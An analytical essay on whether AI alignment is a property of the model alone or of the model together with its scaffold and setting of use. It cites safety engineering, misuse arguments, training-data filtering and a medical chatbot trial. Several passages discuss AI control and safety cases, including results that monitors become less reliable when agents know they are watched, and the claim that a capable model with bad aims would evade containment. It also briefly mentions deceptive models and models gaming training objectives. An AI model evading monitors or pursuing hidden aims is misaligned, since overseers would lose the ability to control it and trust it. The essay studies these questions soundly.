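# Alignment as a property of the human-AI system or of the model alone

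## What is being claimed, and how a case can test it

AI alignment is the work of getting artificial intelligence systems to behave as people intend. Most of this work has focused on models, the trained neural networks inside products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers train a model, test it, and judge from the results how aligned it is. Others, many of them from safety engineering or the study of how people use computers, think the word "aligned" should describe more than the model. Almost everyone uses a model through a product that a company has built around it, for their own purposes and with more or less supervision, and whether they get what they wanted depends on all of these. The sociotechnical claim is that alignment belongs to the model and its surroundings together. Its opponents give what can be called the model-centric reply, that a model's own goals and capabilities limit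 what any surroundings can achieve.

### Model, scaffold and context

Suppose a supermarket puts a recipe assistant on its website. The *model* is the trained network that writes the answers. It consists of its weights (the numbers that training adjusted) and the dispositions and abilities that training gave it. The supermarket probably rents the model, and the same network may also be drafting legal letters for somebody else. The *scaffold* is everything the supermarket's developers build directly around the model, including the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the customer types anything), a tool for searching the stock, a memory of past orders and the chat box. The *context* is the setting of use. In this case, a father in a hurry wants a cake for his daughter's class, one of the children has a nut allergy, and nobody at the supermarket reads the conversations.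 Together, the scaffold and context make up the *surroundings*.

The father forgets to mention the allergy and gets a recipe for almond sponge. An extra line in the system prompt telling the model to ask about allergies first would probably have prevented this, as would a model that asks without being told to whenever someone is baking for twenty-five children.

A compact notation for this comes from Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*:

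B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behaviour of the deployed system, M the model, S the scaffold and C the context. Nobody can write out f, so the formula shows only what B depends on. A model can answer the same request differently on two occasions, so it is easiest to think of B as a rate, such as how often the assistant offers nuts to someone who must not serve them. The formula also describes a single moment, but over time C can change M. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of police forces that use a model to predict crime. Officers make more arrests in neighbourhoods that they already over-police, and developers may then retrain the model on those arrests.

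### What each side might mean

The causal version of the sociotechnical claim is that outcomes depend on surroundings, so B changes if S or C changes while M stays fixed. Few people would deny this. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base an influential argument about misuse on the same kind of dependence.

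The evidential version concerns what tests can establish. If B depends on S and C, then tests of the model alone cannot show how a deployment behaves, as Vishwarupe and colleagues argue. That could be true even if the model mattered far more than anything else. McDermid and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with the "safety element out of context", a category in car safety standards for parts that engineers analyse without knowing where they will be used. In their experience, this is hard to do well. An electric motor might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and analysing every possible arrangement is more complicated than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose model has many more possible uses than a motor. Still, if a model lacks an ability under every kind of prompting and help that testers can devise, that is decent evidence that it will also lack the ability in deployments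 nobody has tested.

On the constitutive version there is no such thing as the alignment of a model by itself, much as there is no such thing as a key that fits, full stop. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, offer a measure built this way. They define misalignment, for a given problem area, as the probability that two agents drawn at random from a population hold incompatible goals. The agents can be people, AI systems or both. Where there are just two goals and each excludes the other, the formula is

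misalignment = 2 × n₁ × n₂ / (n × (n − 1))

with n₁ and n₂ the numbers of agents holding each goal and n the total. Take an invented population of four shoppers and one AI assistant. The assistant and two of the shoppers want the cheapest basket, and the other two shoppers want the healthiest. Misalignment is 2 × 3 × 2 / (5 × 4), or 0.6. Now replace the two health-minded shoppers with bargain hunters. Misalignment drops to zero, and nothing about the assistant has changed. Kierans and colleagues regard this as a strength, because it lets the same AI be aligned with some people on some matters and misaligned with others. But the score belongs to the whole population, and a group containing no AI at all would have one too. A developer who wants to know whether to retrain the assistant learns little from it.

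No experiment is likely to settle the constitutive version. Dobbe, drawing on a critique by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, warns that causal methods in machine learning tend to mistake constitutive relationships for causal ones. If the users' wishes are part of what "aligned" means, swapping the users changes the standard of measurement, and reporting the result as an effect of the users on the system would be this mistake. One can instead ask whether the constitutive version is a useful way to talk.

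The model-centric reply comes in a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that the model constrains the outcome, so that with S and C fixed, a different M gives a different B. For example, a system prompt cannot supply chemistry that the model never learned. This is compatible with the causal version, since B can depend on M, S and C at once. The strong form is that no surroundings can override the model, so a sufficiently capable model with bad aims will get round whatever people build to contain it.

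Safety cases, the structured arguments engineers use to justify calling a system acceptably safe, help identify the strong form of the reply. McDermid and colleagues describe three proposed building blocks for safety cases about powerful models: inability (the model could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting), control (existing measures would prevent it) and trustworthiness (the model could do it, but would not). Inability and trustworthiness depend mainly on M, while control depends mainly on S and C. The strong reply is therefore a forecast that, as models improve, the inability argument will fail first, then the control argument, and safety will come to depend on whether the model is trustworthy.

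*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects results on the limits of monitoring that give some support to the second step. In one, researchers constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. In another, monitors became less reliable when the agents were aware of the monitoring. These results count against particular safeguards, and the filter result concerns models built for the proof. They do not show that every safeguard must fail, including crude ones such as giving the model no network connection. Großmann also argues that, for sufficiently expressive architectures, no general procedure can decide whether a system satisfies a non-trivial alignment property on every input, so certifying the model is not a simple alternative to securing its surroundings.

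### How much of the dispute is about a word

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a deliberately narrow definition: an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. He later called this *intent alignment*, and in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, he described a misaligned system as one working at cross purposes to humanity. The definition concerns motives and leaves out knowledge and skill. In Christiano's example, an AI that goes out to buy apples because it believes its user likes them is aligned but mistaken if the user prefers oranges. He also excluded techniques such as locking an AI in a secure box, because they deal with a difference in preferences without removing it.

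*Outcome alignment* means that the results of using the AI are what the people concerned intended. This differs from the AI having good intentions, and either can occur without the other. The recipe assistant that recommended almond sponge may have been trying its best for the father, even though the result was not what he intended. Another assistant's model might steer every customer towards expensive almonds, but a filter could remove nuts from any recipe for a children's party, so the cake would be fine despite the model's bad intentions.

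Distinguishing these two terms resolves much of the disagreement. Intent alignment is, almost by definition, a fact about the model, while outcome alignment is by definition a fact about everything that affects the outcome. Two people can agree on every observable detail of the almond sponge case and still disagree about whether the system was aligned, because one means intent alignment and the other means outcome alignment. There are also intermediate notions, such as the one in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, which calls an agent "impact aligned" if it takes no actions that humans would judge bad or dangerous. This standard applies to the agent but concerns its conduct rather than its motives. "Sociotechnical alignment" has a separate meaning in research on language technology, where it refers to whether an AI's behaviour is socially desirable, according to *Structuring the Space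 of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026). That paper reviewed 281 papers on the subject, and its annotators' most common label for a paper's goal was "underspecified".

Großmann points out that if outcome alignment counts every bad result as misalignment, the word becomes a catch-all for failure and no observation could count against it. He imagines an AI that invents the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Its makers would have been delighted, but if Transformers later severely harmed society, a standard based purely on consequences would make that AI misaligned in retrospect. He proposes specifying the intention beforehand, as negligence law judges conduct by what people could have known at the time.

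Some of the disagreement remains even after the terms are clarified. Christiano conceded that "trying" is imprecise when applied to an AI, and that "what H wants", where H is the person giving the orders, is even less precise. If a model pursues opposite goals under different system prompts, its intent may not be a fact about its weights at all. Whether a model with bad intent can cause harm even in good surroundings is an empirical question that definitions can't settle. So is whether good intent is enough, which Großmann doubts because individually aligned systems may still be harmful collectively.

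### Where the sociotechnical claim comes from

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the main source of the safety-engineering half of the argument. In MIT News' *QA with Nancy Leveson*, she dates her field, system safety, to the 1950s, when aerospace engineers developed it for American intercontinental missiles. *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes the field's central idea from her book *Engineering a Safer World*: "Safety is a system property, not a component property". In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) use a valve as an example. An engineer can examine the valve alone and determine its reliability, which is the probability that it will do what its specification requires. But the plant's safety depends on how the valve interacts with the rest of the plant, so a valve that is safe in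 one plant may be dangerous in another.

Their example of an accident without a broken part is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The lander had a sensor in each leg to detect the ground. The software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the craft might tip over. The sensors were known to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent, but the software requirements did not include this, according to *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017). The most likely explanation is that the software took that signal for a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres up. The legs unfolded correctly, and the software did what its programmers intended, since they had been told that such a signal meant the ground, but nobody had accounted for the interaction between the two.

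The parts still matter to the safety of the system. The lander would have been saved if the software had ignored the sensors until the legs had settled, or if the sensors had not produced the false signal. Calling safety a property of the system means only that it cannot be established by inspecting the parts separately.

Dobbe applies Leveson's lessons to AI and concludes that design choices about the model or algorithm cannot make an AI system safe on their own. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) similarly calls safety work on the model important but not sufficient. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) is sympathetic to Leveson's accident model but lists its usefulness for AI among the open questions. Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents and losses, which are outcomes, so her work strongly supports the claim about outcome alignment but has little bearing on intent alignment. *From Silos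 to Systems* also notes that her methods developed around technologies where people agree on what counts as unsafe, as they do about an aeroplane crash. There is no such agreement about what a chatbot should say to a teenager.

A supporter of the model-centric reply would add that valves do not want anything. The lander's software neither wanted to shut down early nor looked for a way to do it. This is a fair objection to the comparison with a valve, but a weaker one to the theory as a whole, because Leveson's systems also include people as components. Dulac and colleagues discuss employees whose career ambitions conflict with their organisation's safety goals. An AI model with its own aims looks more like such an employee than like a valve, though the resemblance may be limited. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies Leveson's method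 to loss of control over AI, grants that an AI component differs from a human one in many important respects.

The other half of the argument comes from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Donald Norman, one of its founders, described two gulfs that a user has to cross. The gulf of execution lies between wanting something and knowing which command will produce it, and the gulf of evaluation between seeing the screen and knowing what state the system is in. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, argue that AI changes the crossing. In older software the user picks an operation, such as deleting a word. With AI the user describes a result and leaves the operations to the machine. From this they derive three objectives, which they illustrate with someone who asks a coding assistant to write an app for keeping a to-do list:

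- *Specification alignment* is agreement on what to do. Before writing anything, the assistant might reply that it will build the app in JavaScript and HTML and let users add and delete items. The user can then object. It also runs the other way, as when the assistant explains that it cannot write in the language the user asked for.
- *Process alignment* is agreement on how to do it. The assistant describes which libraries and coding style it will use, and the user can change them.
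- *Evaluation alignment* is help with checking the result. The assistant might comment the code or run it in a safe test environment, so that the user can see whether it works. A more demanding version asks that the user understand the output as well as verify it.

All three depend heavily on the interface. Terry and colleagues describe a spreadsheet tool that turns a request into code, then translates the code back into plain-language steps that the user can edit and resubmit. The father with the cake needed something much simpler. If the assistant had opened with "a cake for twenty-five children, no dietary restrictions", he would probably have noticed the part about dietary restrictions.

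Terry and colleagues leave deceptive AI out of their scope, which matters for the dispute because all these mechanisms rely on the assistant describing its plans and work honestly. If the comments in the code are misleading, an interface that displays them prominently makes things worse. The framework shows how much a cooperative model's surroundings can do, which is of great practical importance, but it does not weaken the strong form of the model-centric reply.

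### Two questions to ask of a case

A particular case can test most of these versions through two counterfactual questions. Would the outcome have been different with another model in the same surroundings? Would it have been different with the same model in other surroundings? A yes to the first supports the weak form of the reply, and a yes to the second supports the causal version of the claim. Evidence for the strong form would be a model for which the outcome would not have changed in any other surroundings, however good.

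Dobbe recounts an accident that illustrates the questions. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. American federal investigators found that the car's automated control system could not identify the crossing lorry, and that the system's design let the driver stop paying attention to the road for long periods. With a better vision system, the car would have braked even if the driver was just as inattentive. If the car had kept the same vision system but required the driver to pay attention, the driver would probably have braked. The answer to both questions is therefore yes, and the natural next question is how much each flaw contributed to the accident.

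That question often has no answer, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a company can run an AI agent on either a careful or a reckless model, in a setting that is either sealed off from the internet or open to it. The invented figures in the table are the share of runs that end in harm.

| | Sealed surroundings | Open surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Careful model | 1% | 2% |
| Reckless model | 1% | 80% |

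When the company moves from the careful model in sealed surroundings to the reckless model in open ones, harm rises from 1 to 80 per cent. If it changes the model first, harm stays at 1 per cent and opening the surroundings then adds all 79 points, so the surroundings seem entirely to blame. If it opens the surroundings first, harm rises by 1 point and changing the model adds the other 78, so the model seems to blame. Both accounts use the same four numbers, and nothing in the table favours either order.

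The trouble comes from an *interaction effect*, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. From the safe starting point, the reckless model alone adds nothing to the harm rate and open surroundings alone add 1 point, so simple addition would predict a rate of 2 per cent for the two together. The actual rate is 80 per cent, and the other 78 points come from the combination. There would be no interaction if opening the surroundings raised the rate from 1 to 21 per cent for the careful model and from 11 to 31 per cent for the reckless one. Opening the surroundings would then add 20 points with either model, the reckless model would add 10 in either setting, and each factor's share would be the same whichever was changed first.

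The rise can still be divided by averaging over the two orders, a method known in game theory as the Shapley value, which gives 39 points to the model and 40 to the surroundings. That is a reasonable convention for splitting a bill, but it describes neither of the changes the company could actually make, which the two counterfactual questions do address. Starting from the bad corner of the table, going back to the careful model removes 78 points and sealing the surroundings removes 79. Together that comes to 157 points of prevention for a rise of 79, which makes no sense as a division of blame but is sensible as advice, because either change alone would undo all or nearly all of the rise. The advice also depends on what is fixed. On these figures, the choice of model matters a great deal to a company that cannot seal its surroundings, but a company that has already sealed them gains nothing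 by changing it. The strong form of the reply is in effect a prediction that, for a capable enough model, no seal will hold the figure in the bottom left cell at 1 per cent.

After a real accident, investigators usually have only a single run from the bottom right cell. They have to fill in the rest from experiments on similar systems or from engineering judgement, and they can easily describe an untried alternative so favourably that it would be bound to help. "Another model" therefore has to mean one that existed or that developers could plausibly have trained, and "other surroundings" has to mean something that somebody could have built at the time.

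## Can a model refuse harmful uses it cannot see?

Someone who uses an AI model to do harm usually has information that the model lacks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based an argument for the sociotechnical claim on this gap in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in 2024 in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. Companies were putting much of their safety effort into the model itself. Before a release, they had people try to provoke it into harmful answers (red teaming) and trained it to refuse similar requests. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that this could not be enough for most kinds of misuse, however good the training became.

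### The phishing email

A phishing email persuades its reader to open something harmful. It might tell an office worker that a deadline has moved and ask her to check the attached schedule. In small tests of their own, Narayanan and Kapoor had found that language models could write persuasive emails like this, tailored to one person from public information. Their argument that training cannot prevent it goes roughly as follows:

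1. The text of the email is harmless in itself. Real colleagues write to each other about deadlines and attachments all day.
2. The harm lies in the attachment, or in the web page behind the link.
3. Whoever asks for the email need not show the model either of these, so a phisher and a project manager can send it exactly the same request.
4. A model can respond only to what it receives. It has to treat the two requests alike, and the only way to refuse every phishing email is to refuse to write emails.

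Suppose a model receives 1,000 such requests, all indistinguishable, and ten come from phishers. If its developers train it to refuse half, it will on average turn away five phishers and 495 honest users. If they train it to refuse 90 per cent, it will on average turn away nine phishers and 891 honest users. Training can change the refusal rate, but the model will still turn away, on average, 99 honest users for each phisher. A more intelligent model would do no better. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor consider the problem more fundamental than jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's training), which they think developers might be able to fix.

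The argument covers only requests that are indistinguishable from harmless ones. A phisher who asks for "a phishing email", or who has the same AI agent build the fake login page as well, reveals his purpose, and a well-trained model can refuse him. But he controls what information the model receives, so he can split the job into separate requests and try again. Refusal training is therefore more likely to stop careless phishers than careful ones.

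Someone other than the user might supply the missing information. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes verifying who users are, through an institutional affiliation or the kind of identity check that banks perform, and answering sensitive questions only for people with suitable credentials. A verified affiliation is harder to fake than typing "I am a virologist" into a chat box. This looks promising for virology but would do little about phishing, because there is no credential for writing ordinary messages, such as a reminder about a deadline.

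Narayanan and Kapoor propose putting most defences where attackers use the model's output. An email scanner can check the link that the model never saw. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's hundreds of requests after the fact and perhaps match them against an actual attack. In terms of the two counterfactual questions, replacing one competent email-writing model with another would leave the office worker just as exposed, but adding a good scanner might protect her.

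Their other two examples have the same structure. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask concerns ordinary synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of never helping one. A model that never wrote anything false could still summarise true news stories for a propagandist, who would then add the misleading framing. They cite research in which true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did.

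The biology example also relies on the factual claim that information about creating pathogens is readily available online and the practical steps are the hard part. Developers have since become more cautious. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said in 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or produce weapons of this kind, and that OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent. These precautions don't show that a model has helped anyone build a weapon, but they concern the practical steps, where Narayanan and Kapoor had expected models to give only some general help.

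### How far the argument reaches

Narayanan and Kapoor defend a narrower claim than their essay's title suggests. They say they are writing mainly about misuse, and that their argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and models that game their training objectives. They also say red teaming and alignment training are not useless. They allow exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. In these cases, a model can correctly refuse without further context.

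The original version of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception. They corrected the text after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject consented, so the problem is the same as with phishing. They still think that refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile trade-off, and many developers make it.

That correction seems to me to matter more than its place in a footnote suggests.

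A model can always avoid a harmful use it cannot see by refusing every request that looks the same, so the main question is how much usefulness it loses by doing so. Most assistants would lose little by refusing all requests for nudes. Refusing all requests for emails would make them close to useless, and refusing all bioengineering requests falls somewhere in between.

The phishing argument also has little bearing on the case that most worries supporters of the model-centric reply, a model with aims of its own. In the phishing example, the user has the bad intention, and the model helps because it lacks that information. A model with its own aim of deceiving the office worker would not lack it. Replacing that model with one that had no such aim would remove the threat, whereas replacing one model that unknowingly writes phishing emails with another would not stop phishers. An email scanner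 might catch both kinds of email, but the phishing argument doesn't show whether outside defences can hold against a capable model that is trying to evade them. Narayanan and Kapoor list misuse and misalignment as distinct risks in a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

### Where to intervene, and whose property it is

In May 2024, Cullen O'Keefe replied to the claim that AI safety is not a model property with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a post in *Jural Networks*, a newsletter on AI and law. He agreed with a number of the points made for the claim but rejected it as a blanket rule. By "sometimes a model property" he meant that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model. Other measures belong in the product or its setting, and deciding where each one belongs takes skill.

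This is hard to fault as advice, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept part of it. They want defences against misuse to lie "primarily" outside the model, which leaves room for some inside it. They also appeal to the least cost avoider principle, the legal idea that responsibility falls on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, similarly advise policymakers to identify the harm precisely and then the actor best placed to prevent it. Policymakers who follow that advice will sometimes place the defence in the model and sometimes in the email scanner.

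But what a property belongs to and where it is best to intervene are separate questions. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander came from an interaction between its parts, yet a small change to one part, the software, would have prevented it. A guard dog's bad temper belongs to the dog, but its owner may still do better to build a fence than to retrain it. So O'Keefe can be right about interventions without refuting the essay's title. His reply does weaken the inference from "safety is not a model property" to "defences must mostly lie outside the model", because that inference needs evidence, for each harm, about the expense and drawbacks of defences inside and outside the model.

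The question about properties can be made more precise with an idea from *AI as systems not just models*. When developers report how well a model did on a test, they have usually tuned the prompts and tools to get the best result they can. The reported score is therefore roughly

score(m) ≈ the maximum of score(s) over all systems s built on model m

Safety testers search for bad behaviour in the same way. This approach treats the worst that anyone could do with a model, in any surroundings, as a property of the model, even though somebody has to build those surroundings to discover it. This property is uninformative about misuse in general. Narayanan and Kapoor say that red teaming should not be expected to settle whether a model can be misused, because the answer is always yes. But when a harm requires unusual knowledge or skill, one model might enable much less of it than another even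 at worst, and developers have tried to lower that maximum.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place and teaches it not to share that knowledge. This is a weak defence for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and retrain it. O'Brien and colleagues report that existing safeguards typically fail within a few hundred steps of retraining. EleutherAI, the research institute where several of them work, adds in its post *Deep Ignorance* that suppressing knowledge is a plausible defence only when users reach the model through an interface that its developer monitors. A developer that publishes the weights gives up control of the scaffold and the context, so it has to build whatever protection it can into the model before release.

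O'Brien and colleagues tried keeping the knowledge out of the models. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A filter checked every training document for terms associated with hazardous biology, and more than 90 per cent of documents passed. The strictest version discarded the rest. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the final phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless. The researchers then tested the models with a public exam on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself.

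The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on a fill-in-the-blank form of the biology exam. The researchers then retrained the models on the missing biology, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted this retraining for 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text, more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2025), Stephen Casper, one of the lead researchers, said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. The paper itself includes a caution that 10,000 steps is not a great deal, and that an attacker who can run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. Finding good training material may be the bigger obstacle, since the exam and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000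 to produce.

An attacker can also skip the retraining and give the model the relevant text to read. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, intended to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract in front of them. With the abstract in the prompt, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. This is an interaction effect, in which filtering makes a large difference when the model has to rely on its memory and little when the text is provided. Another technique, which scrambles the model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up, did block these open-book answers. No defence the team tested withstood retraining and open-book access together.

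How much filtering helps therefore depends partly on whether the dangerous information is easy to find, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim in their biology example. If it is, an attacker can paste it in or let the model search for it, and filtering helps little. Filtering helps more where the information is scarce, or where a novice would not know what to look for.

In October 2026, Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried removing material about hacking from a model's training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model, K3.1 Pro, is the earlier open-weight model K3 with much more training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related documents in the training data and security exercises in the model's practice tasks. It removed both from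 the version it meant to publish and kept the general programming material. Moonshot also could not rely on refusals to prevent misuse. According to CAISI, the American testing body, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks when British and American government testers tried it.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's test of exploiting real, recently disclosed flaws. K3 had solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks, the released K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent, and a version trained with the security material left in solved 90.5 per cent. The further training would thus have added 57.2 points, and removing the security material prevented 9.5 of them, or about a sixth.

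This probably achieved so much less than the biology filter mainly because attacking software is largely programming. A model that can find a bug in unfamiliar code already has much of the skill needed to exploit it, and Moonshot wanted to keep the programming skill. This resembles the phishing problem, but it arises in choosing training data rather than in answering requests. Timing may also matter, since Moonshot began with a finished model and O'Brien and colleagues began from nothing. The hacking test was also closer to an open-book exam, because the model received the program's source code and a hint. Moonshot's comparison cannot separate these explanations.

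The value of the 9.5-point reduction depends on what attackers could already get. Moonshot defended the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation to judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. The cuts made K3.1 Pro a slightly worse hacking tool than DeepSeek's model, when it would otherwise have been a better one. So a modest change to the model may have prevented the release from giving attackers a stronger open model than they already had, but only because of what else was available for download that month.

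Filtering may be even less useful against bad aims than against hacking. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with other researchers' attempts to filter out toxic and other harmful text, which did not consistently make models harder to corrupt. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because a model can learn it only from a small share of its training documents. They think it fails for propensities, such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests, because these don't require precise knowledge. If they are right, developers will need a way to rid a model of a bad aim other than deleting the documents that mention it.

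## A medical advice trial in which the models did better without their users

A phisher withholds facts from a model on purpose, but people who want honest help can do it by accident because they don't know which facts matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well ordinary people could use chatbots to work out what was wrong with them in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the models behind chatbots.) When given the full details of a case, the models nearly always named a plausible illness, but most of the people who consulted them did not.

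### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, each with symptoms, some facts about the patient's life and a medical history. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache on a night out. The doctors included details irrelevant to the illness so that participants would have to decide what to mention. They revised each scenario until they all agreed on what the patient should do, on a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and their combined lists became the answer key.

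Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine being the patient. They randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups chatted with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most of them meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 answers per group.

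For each scenario, the participant chose a step on the five-step scale, which was correct if it matched the doctors' choice. The participant also named every medical condition that seemed relevant, and this answer was correct if at least one condition was in the answer key, even if others were wrong. The researchers gave the models the full scenarios and the same two questions to see what they could do alone.

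The models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases when working alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The control group, who used the sources they already had, did better than the chatbot users. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which works out at very roughly 45 per cent of cases.

The gap was smaller for deciding what to do next. The models alone chose the right step in 56.3 per cent of cases, while their users did so in fewer than 44.2 per cent, about the same as the control group. This is arguably the more important question, since it decides whether somebody with a brain haemorrhage goes to hospital, and the models were mediocre at it even without users.

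### Where the right answers were lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for the conditions the models mentioned. The table compares how often each model named at least one relevant condition when given the full scenario and when talking to a participant.

| | Alone | In conversation | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 29.0 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 32.2 |
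| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 17.6 |
| Average | 94.9% | 68.6% | 26.3 |

So about 26 points were lost before the model named a relevant condition. At least another 34 were lost afterwards, because the participants' final answers were correct in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases. Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation, although the margins of error for the conversation results overlap.

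To find out why, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of a model with a scenario. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant, playing a patient with gallstones, never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

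The models also made mistakes of their own. Two of them gave too much weight to a single minor term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Two people playing the student with the headache sent GPT-4o very similar messages, both describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly sent that person to emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would have asked how the headache started and worried about meningitis, which was in the answer key for this scenario and can cause all three symptoms they both reported.

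The later loss, between the model's suggestions and the participant's answer, has a different explanation. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. A GP who worked on the trial adds, in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, that participants did not always notice or remember the right diagnosis when the chatbot mentioned it. Some judged the advice by how confident it sounded, including one who said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

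The scoring may exaggerate this later loss. It did not penalize wrong guesses, so a longer list of conditions was more likely to include a correct one. A model answering alone could give a long list, while participants usually named one or two conditions. A participant who sensibly narrowed the model's suggestions down to a single wrong one scored zero, but might have scored a point by copying out all of them without understanding any.

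In Terry and colleagues' terms, the incomplete messages are a problem of specification alignment, and the poor choices are a problem of evaluation alignment. The distinction is useful in practice here because a chatbot could ask excellent questions and still leave its user with a confusing list.

### What exams and simulated patients missed

Developers usually test medical models on exam questions, which are cheap and have clear answers. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in the trial's scenarios from MedQA, a widely used set based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly reached the human pass mark of about 60 per cent, but their scores had little relation to how well people did with them. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions about an illness while fewer than 20 per cent of its users' answers were correct.

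A more realistic test replaces the patient with a second model. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and let it consult each of the three models. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results also varied much too little. For 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right step on the scale or none did.

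The simulated patients didn't even indicate which scenarios real people would find hard. If they had tracked real people perfectly, then when they scored ten points higher on a scenario, real people would have scored about ten points higher too. The actual difference was two to three points for choosing the right step, and there was no relationship for naming conditions.

This strongly supports the evidential version of the sociotechnical claim, which is that tests of a model alone cannot establish how it will behave in use. Adam Mahdi, one of the trial's senior researchers, compares chatbots to new medicines, which must go through clinical trials (University of Oxford, 2026). A bad exam result would still have been informative, because a model that lacks the medical knowledge will also lack it with patients.

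Better simulations might narrow the difference between tests and use. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) recorded over 7,000 conversations in which people used a chatbot to help answer questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Training a simulated user on some of these conversations raised the correlation between its predictions of how often real users would answer new questions correctly and their actual results by more than 20 points. Untrained simulations can underestimate or overestimate how well a system works with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares simulated and real American users of AI agents. On the hardest tasks, the agents never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded with 30.8 per cent of real ones. On a group of moderate tasks, they succeeded with 60 per cent of simulated users and 39 per cent of real ones. An accurate simulated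 user would be very useful to developers, but it would not refute the evidential version, because building one takes records of real people using the system. The information about context would still have to come from outside the model.

### How much of this was the model's fault?

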